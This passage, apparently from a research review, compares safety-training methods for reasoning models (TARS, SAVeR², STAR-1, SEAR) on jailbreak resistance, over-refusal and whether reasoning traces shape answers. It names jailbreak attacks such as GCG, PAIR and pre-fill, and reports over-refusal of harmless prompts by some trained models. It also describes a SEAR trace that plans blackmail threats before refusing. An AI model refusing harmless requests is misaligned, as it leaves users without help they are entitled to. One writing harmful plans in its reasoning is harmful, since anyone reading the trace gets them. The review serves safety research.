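| SAVeR² | 82.66 | 92.80 | 94.28 | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 |

(The paper prints 65.80 for the safety of the untrained 14B model, but the eight scores in that row average 60.80.)

TARS made all three models much safer, so the method works beyond the one small model that Kim and colleagues used. It also preserved general abilities better than plain GRPO or STAR-1 at every size, although some differences are tiny. One of the five capability tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the average by 0.67 points. On safety, TARS was roughly level with plain GRPO at 1.5B, behind it at 7B and ahead at 14B. Model size doesn't easily explain the drop at 7B, which may reflect how that training run went.

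SAVeR² led at every size, but the safety average favours it because two of the eight scores depend on whether the trace correctly identifies the risk, which SAVeR² trains for and TARS does not. At 7B, TARS scored 29.38 on the score that measures this directly, and SAVeR² scored 77.92. Without those two scores, TARS averages 93.7, 86.1 and 96.8 at the three sizes, and SAVeR² averages 98.4, 97.8 and 99.5. This reduces the gap at 14B from almost 10 points to less than 3.

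The retest also doesn't compare TARS and plain GRPO on over-refusal, which Sun and colleagues measured in a separate table that includes neither method. The two methods' close safety scores are therefore hard to interpret. Rewarding safety alone taught early versions of TARS to refuse harmless requests, so plain GRPO could match TARS on safety and still be much less helpful.

SAVeR² has a similar problem, in that its best safety scores and its low refusal rate come from different models. The safety scores of its 7B model match those of a version trained without harmless prompts, which are meant to discourage refusals. That version refused 42% of XSTest's safe prompts. Adding harmless prompts to its training cut this to 10%, but also lowered the defence success rate on one set of jailbreaks from 98.4% to 95.6%.

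An appendix gives results for jailbreaks closer to those in the TARS paper. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, another standard test set. The attacks include TAP, which extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once. Sun and colleagues do not state the size of the models.

| Attack | TARS | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
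| GCG | 84% | 89% | 84% | 96% |
| PAIR | 96% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| TAP | 98% | 98% | 92% | 98% |

TARS resisted PAIR and TAP about as well as the best methods but was again weakest against GCG. This fits Kim and colleagues' own results, in which TARS was safe about 90% of the time under GCG and 94% under PAIR.

### Whether reinforcement learning beats SFT

The retest gives less support to the claim that RL produces safer models than SFT. STAR-1 uses only SFT, yet its safety average matched TARS's at 1.5B and was higher at 7B and 14B. Without the two scores that depend on the trace, STAR-1 averages 93.1 at 1.5B, 93.8 at 7B and 95.8 at 14B, which is slightly below TARS at 1.5B and 14B but well above it at 7B. However, STAR-1's 7B model refused 30% of XSTest's safe prompts, and there is no matching figure for TARS.

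In December 2025, *Beyond SFT* reported a more controlled comparison. It trained the same models on the same STAR-1 prompts, once by SFT on STAR-1's example outputs and once by RL with a general reward model. It measured safety on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and on AIR-Bench, which is based on regulations and company policies. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
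|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| with SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| with RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| with SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| with RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL was safer in all four comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.07. It also did better on most of the mathematics and science tests, though SFT beat it on GPQA for Qwen3-8B. The direction of these results agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, but the study did not test jailbreaks such as GCG or PAIR, or measure over-refusal. AIR-Bench scores a model by how often it refuses, so an overly cautious model would score well.

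The choice of SFT data mattered much more than the switch to RL. On AttaQ, SFT with SafeChain's examples left the DeepSeek model at 0.37, no safer than before, and lowered Qwen3-8B from 0.73 to 0.49. Kim and colleagues trained their main SFT model on DeepSeek-R1 outputs without filtering like STAR-1's. Their result is therefore good evidence that RL beats SFT on that kind of data, but it doesn't show how TARS would compare with SFT on carefully filtered examples if both were tested on the same jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

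## Whether the reasoning adapts to the request and shapes the answer

Results on refusals and jailbreaks cannot show whether TARS's reasoning is adaptive, as its name claims, because RL could improve a model just by changing its immediate reaction to a prompt. The reasoning trace might then only justify a decision the model had already reached. Kim and colleagues offer evidence that TARS writes more about ambiguous requests and represents harmful and harmless prompts differently. Whether the reasoning changes the decision is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from later work.

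### Longer reasoning on ambiguous requests

Kim and colleagues ran the TARS model trained at λ = 0.5 on Sorry-Bench, a set of risky requests sorted by topic. They expected brief reasoning on clearly harmful topics and longer reasoning on ambiguous ones. The average lengths, in tokens, fit that expectation:

| Topic | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes or torts | 306 | 249 |
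| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 |

In one example, the model refused a hate-speech request in 245 tokens. It wrote 593 tokens when another user asked for advice on removing a driver-assistance system, considering the legal implications, the need for a professional, what the system does, and possible reasons for removing it, such as customisation.

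Another explanation for this pattern is that the model reasons for longer when it is going to help. The average trace is 58% longer for unqualified advice than for hate speech, while the average answer is 3.7 times as long. A refusal rarely needs 609 tokens, so the model was probably helping with many of the advice requests. Planning a helpful answer lengthens the trace even if the request was easy to judge. In the driver-assistance example, a helpful answer would cover the legal implications and the need for a professional anyway.

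The published averages combine refusals with helpful answers, so they cannot separate the two explanations. If the ambiguous requests that the model refused still had longer traces than the other refused requests, planning a helpful answer could not explain the difference. Kim and colleagues also report these lengths only for TARS. The SFT model it started from, or DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the original traces, might show the same pattern.

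### How the model represents prompts

The second piece of evidence concerns how the model represents a prompt internally before it starts to reason. Kim and colleagues took the final-layer embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model) for XSTest's safe prompts and for prompts produced by the GCG attack. They used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to points on a two-dimensional map, then fitted a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups.

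On their project page, Kim and colleagues give the margins as 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for RL without reasoning. They suggest that training a model to reason helpfully also improves how it processes prompts, because the training updates all its weights.

However, a larger margin does not always come with a better safety-refusal trade-off. RL without reasoning has the smallest margin, yet its trade-off was better than SFT's. Something other than this separation must explain that result.

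The choice of harmful prompts is a bigger problem. XSTest's prompts do not contain GCG's odd strings of characters, so a model could separate the two sets by detecting the strings rather than any harm. GCG also tailors its strings to each model, so the four margins probably come from four different sets of attack prompts. A better test would use harmful prompts without the strings, or add similar strings to the harmless prompts.

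The measurement is also fragile. UMAP does not preserve distances reliably, so a margin of 2 on one model's map may not mean the same as a margin of 2 on another's. The width also depends on C, the setting that controls how heavily the support vector machine penalises points on the wrong side or inside the margin. A lower C generally produces a wider margin, and the paper gives C as 1.0 while the project page gives it as 0.1.

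Even if this result were reliable, it would not show that the reasoning affects the answer when the model responds. If a model can already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before it generates any text, the reasoning trace may have little effect on its answer.

### Whether the reasoning changes the decision

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this directly on four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Its main tests used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, and four classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

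They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first token itself predicted almost nothing. The probe also worked within the harmful prompts alone and within the harmless prompts alone, so it was not just telling the two sets apart.

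An early prediction does not prove that the reasoning is idle, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, because some requests are easy to judge at once. They therefore cut each trace at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they divide equally. (Eight coin flips would average 0.875.) After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what a 95-to-5 split would give, so the opening of the trace usually settles the outcome. The model could still do some real thinking in the opening, but in a TARS trace of 300 to 450 tokens that would be only a few sentences.

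Ri and colleagues also compared each model's usual decision across 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without. Between 70% and 97% of decisions stayed the same, and no model consistently improved on both kinds of error. With thinking, three models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more.

Changing the amount of thinking had similar effects. For most of the models, more thinking meant more compliance, which offers another possible reason why long traces and helpful answers go together. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point made little difference. (In the SafeChain experiments, by contrast, forcing DeepSeek's models to reason for much longer made them safer.)

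Some reasoning traces appear to change direction, for example by raising a safety concern and then deciding to help. Ri and colleagues found such swings in 15–34% of traces. They sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after, and the refusal rate did not change significantly for 71–92% of the swings. When it did, it nearly always moved in the direction the text implied.

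The study also applied nine safety methods to the four models, and none reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any model. Ri and colleagues cite TARS but did not test it. The closest method they tested was RAPO, which, like TARS, follows a short SFT stage with GRPO on harmful and harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, RAPO cut harmful compliance from 86.9% to 34.7% but raised over-refusal from 6% to 35%. On two of the other models, it increased both. These results are a reason to doubt that a recipe like TARS automatically produces deliberation, but RAPO's rewards differ from those of TARS, and all four models were much larger than Kim and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model.

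Asking a model to reason without training it to do so seems to achieve even less. In *Refuse without Refusal*, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of safety-trained models produced only small, mixed changes in false refusals.

There is some evidence on TARS itself in the retest by Sun and colleagues. One of their tests, Beyond Safe Answers, scores separately whether the answer is safe and whether the trace correctly identifies the risk. The TARS models scored as follows:

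| Model size | Safe answer | Risk correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 95.0% | 26.9% |
| 7B | 92.4% | 29.4% |
| 14B | 98.8% | 42.6% |

For at least 56% of the prompts at every size, TARS gave a safe answer without a correct account of the risk in its trace. This does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, because a trace might fail this test and still contain a good enough reason to refuse. But the models did not need a correct analysis to reach a safe answer. Under GCG, TARS also sometimes gave safe answers after harmful reasoning, so the answer does not always follow from the trace.

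The best evidence for the reasoning is that TARS had a better trade-off than RL without reasoning, which used the same rewards. Learning to reason therefore helped, perhaps because the model's answer depends on its trace, or perhaps because the training improved its initial response to a prompt. Running a trained TARS model with an empty trace and counting how many decisions change would help to distinguish these explanations.

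### The "rubber stamp" critique

Kim and Kumar, two of the researchers behind TARS, raised similar doubts in June 2026. They argue that reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already chosen. They contrast it with mathematics, where a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. They think a model facing an ambiguous request should likewise be able to explore the harmful interpretation without committing to it.

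To see whether current models do this, they gave 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Olmo-3-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They did not test TARS. They used OpenAI's Moderation API to score the harmfulness of each reasoning trace and each answer. Most traces contained little harmful material, and more harmful traces tended to come with more harmful answers.

Kim and Kumar give an example of each pattern. When a user asked how a café could help passengers sneak packages through an airport, Qwen3-4B immediately called the request illegal and refused. When another user asked how to trick a supermarket's self-checkout, Qwen3-1.7B considered possible methods throughout its reasoning trace and then gave a plan.

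This test is weak evidence for the "rubber stamp" claim. All the prompts were harmful, so safe reasoning followed by a refusal was the right response, and the test cannot show whether the models would also have refused an ambiguous request without considering it. The link between harmful traces and harmful answers would also appear if the reasoning were steering the answer. Ri and colleagues' experiments are more convincing because they intervened on the reasoning and measured the effect on the decision.

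### SEAR: separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar's alternative to TARS is Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning (SEAR). It starts from the same SFT model as TARS and also uses GRPO, but on harmful prompts it rewards the trace for exploring the harmful interpretation and the answer for being safe:

$$r_{\text{trace}} = \min(m_{\text{trace}},\ 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - m_{\text{answer}}$$

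Here m is the highest harm score the Moderation API gives that part of the output. Because of the 0.3 cap, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning more harmful than that. On harmless prompts, SEAR rewards only helpfulness.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole output. The answers quickly became safe, but the traces kept growing more harmful. The problem spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. The researchers then skipped outputs whose answers already had the maximum safety score, which made the traces less harmful during training.

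A single total makes it hard for the model to learn which part of an output was good. Suppose one output has a harmless trace and a perfectly safe answer, so it earns 0 + 1 = 1. Another has a trace and an answer that both score 0.3 for harm, so it earns 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The first did no exploring and the second failed to recover, but GRPO treats them as equally good.

SEAR instead uses process rewards, giving tokens in the trace the trace's reward and tokens in the answer the answer's reward. GRPO also calculates advantages separately for traces and answers. In the example, training would favour the second output's trace and the first output's answer. With this change, the traces became moderately more harmful while the answers stayed safe.

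The finished model sometimes identifies a problem with a request, then goes back to exploring it before refusing. In Kim and Kumar's main example, the prompt is a guide to blackmailing someone. The reasoning trace starts to follow the guide, identifies this as illegal, returns to planning the threats, and only then reaches a refusal.

Kim and Kumar measured defence success rate under PAIR and GCG, and compliance rate on three sets of ambiguous prompts. They combined the two rates, D and C, into a quadratic mean:

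$$Q = \sqrt{\frac{D^2 + C^2}{2}}$$

| Model | Quadratic mean |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| Both rewards added together, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| TARS-7B | 0.909 |
| Reproduction of TARS's answer-only reward, 1.5B | 0.892 |

The reproduction uses SEAR's training prompts and newer helpfulness reward, so its score is not that of the original TARS model. It is still the fairest comparison for SEAR because the two differ mainly in how they reward reasoning. About half of SEAR's lead came from rewarding exploration at all, and half from using process rewards.

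The quadratic mean is a poor measure of balance. A model that refuses everything has a defence success rate of 1 and a compliance rate of 0, so it scores 0.71. A model with 0.70 on both rates is far more useful but scores 0.70. The harmonic mean, which Sun and colleagues use, would give the first model 0.

But this flaw does not change SEAR's ranking. The most unequal rates that could produce a score of 0.930 are 1 and about 0.85, and their harmonic mean is 0.921. None of the other three models could have a harmonic mean above 0.910, because the harmonic mean cannot exceed the quadratic mean. Still, readers cannot tell from a single average how much of the improvement came from reducing refusals, which is what SEAR was meant to do.

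Kim and Kumar also tested whether the models could recover from harmful reasoning written by another model. In these pre-fill attacks, a model with its safety training removed wrote the first few sentences of a harmful trace, and the tested model had to continue it. SEAR gave the safest answers, a few points ahead of the reproduction of TARS's reward and well ahead of ordinary Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The Moderation API that supplied the training reward also judged these answers, which may favour the models trained on it. The reproduction's strong result suggests that an answer-only reward already teaches models a good deal about how to recover.

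To check that SEAR was not just producing generic harmful text, Kim and Kumar had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how deeply each trace explored the topic of its prompt. SEAR and TARS scored about the same. Kim and Kumar take this as evidence that SEAR's reasoning does more than justify a fixed decision. By that standard TARS's reasoning does too, but a trace written only to justify a fixed decision could be just as relevant to its prompt.

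### Whether the reasoning itself must be safe

SEAR is designed to produce reasoning that other researchers try to prevent. Sun and colleagues hold that both the reasoning trace and the answer must be free of malicious content, because a trace can reveal harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. Removing SAVeR²'s reward for harmless content from the 7-billion-parameter model's training lowered its safety score on WildJailbreak from 98.4 to 66.4, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. But the reward also covers the answer, so this experiment does not show how much a clean trace contributes.

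Kim and Kumar care mainly about the final answer and accept harmful reasoning only as a way to improve it. This position is easier to defend when a company runs the model and hides its reasoning traces. Anyone who runs an open model can read its traces, and SEAR's blackmail trace discusses how to obtain the images and pressure the victim before the model refuses. The cap of 0.3 limits the reward for such material, but it is three times the harm score below which TARS counts an answer as fully safe.

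A model may not need to write out a harmful plan to consider that a request could be harmful. SAVeR² rewards the trace for naming the risk, which requires much less detail. Kim and Kumar say that other kinds of exploration might reduce over-refusal more effectively than following the most harmful path. Sun and colleagues compared SAVeR² with TARS but not with SEAR, so it is unclear whether harmful exploration has any advantage over identifying the risk.
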